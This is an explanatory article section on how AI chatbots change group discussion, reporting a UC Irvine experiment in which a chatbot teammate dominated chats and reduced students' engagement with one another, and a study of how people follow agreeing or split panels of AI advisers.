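An AI member also takes up attention that people might otherwise give one another. SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes an experiment on this from the University of California, Irvine. Nia Nixon, Jaeyoon Choi and colleagues published it in July 2026 as *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*. Students had about 18 minutes in an online chat to decide whether to send rescuers up a mountain as a storm approached. Seventeen groups had three students, and the other 16 had two students and a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.5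 Flash Lite, which the researchers instructed to act as a teammate instead of an assistant.

The chatbot was the most talkative member in each of the 16 groups, but its messages contained less new information than the students' did. The students in those groups also responded less to one another than students in all-student groups. A program that measures how far people pick up on what others have said gave them an average score of 0.065, compared with 0.098 in the all-student groups. They also felt that influence was less equally shared. The more of the conversation the chatbot took up, the less valued the students felt (r = −0.52), though this correlation comes from only 16 groups.

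Students in the AI groups had one human teammate instead of two, which could account for some of these differences. A comparison with pairs of students without a chatbot would have shown how much. But the smaller number of students doesn't obviously explain why each student also contributed less to the conversation, since people usually have more time to speak in a smaller group.

Similarly, *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (2025) found that GPT-4 teammates often took the lead in planning and steering a group's decision. But a talkative AI doesn't always make people talk less. In the city experiment, the AI facilitator's messages averaged 79 words, compared with 9 for human facilitators, and members still sent about as many messages as members of other groups. That AI had instructions to draw out what people knew, whereas the Irvine chatbot took part as a team member.

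The rescue decision had no single right answer, so the Irvine experiment shows that groups communicated differently but not whether they decided better or worse. The difference between the two kinds of group appeared at the start and did not grow during the session. *Out of sync* (2026), a study of students who worked with an AI teammate for five weeks, points out that single-session experiments don't show how such effects develop. People who work with the same AI every day might learn to ignore it and talk to one another again, or they might get used to talking mainly to the AI.

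### One person with several AI advisers

One person can also consult a group of AIs, for example by asking several chatbots the same question. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 260 people in Japan advice from one, three or five AIs. Each person judged 50 cases of one kind: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their partner again. For each case, they gave an answer, read each AI's answer with a short written explanation, then answered again. Every AI was right in 70% of cases.

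Decisions were slightly more accurate with three AIs than with one in the income and dating tasks. In the income task, people were right 73.7% of the time with three AIs and 70.6% with one. In the dating task, median accuracy was 68% with three and 64% with one. The recidivism task showed no reliable difference, and five AIs were not significantly better than one in any task.

How much people relied on three AIs depended heavily on whether the AIs agreed. The table shows how often people changed their first answer when most of the AIs contradicted it.

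| Task and panel | Gave up a wrong answer for correct advice | Gave up a right answer for wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Income, all three agree | 90% | 79% |
| Income, two against one | 46% | 40% |
| Recidivism, all three agree | 54% | 58% |
| Recidivism, two against one | 31% | 25% |
| Dating, all three agree | 59% | 68% |
| Dating, two against one | 37% | 35% |

A unanimous panel made people more likely both to correct their mistakes and to abandon right answers. In the income task, people switched answers in 84% of the cases where a unanimous panel contradicted them. They ended up right in 57% of those cases, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

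One dissenting AI out of five weakened this effect, but people's second answers were still more accurate than their first in all three tasks. When the panel split three to two, the advice did not significantly improve accuracy in any task.

Most people probably followed a unanimous panel because they took its agreement as evidence, although Tsuchiya and Baba describe its pull as conformity pressure. One participant said, "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it." Some participants said they felt they had to go along with the majority, but average ratings of felt pressure were between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. These ratings correlated reliably with switching in only one of the nine combinations of task and panel size. In a second study, with 88 more people, making the AIs seem more human did not affect performance on average.

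Agreement among AIs is weaker evidence that they are right when they tend to make the same mistakes. If the AIs' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 78% of the time in a panel of three and 84% in a panel of five. But the AIs for each task were all decision trees trained on the same 500 cases, so they probably shared many errors. If a claims handler consults three chatbots built on one underlying model, the chatbots are likely to share errors too.
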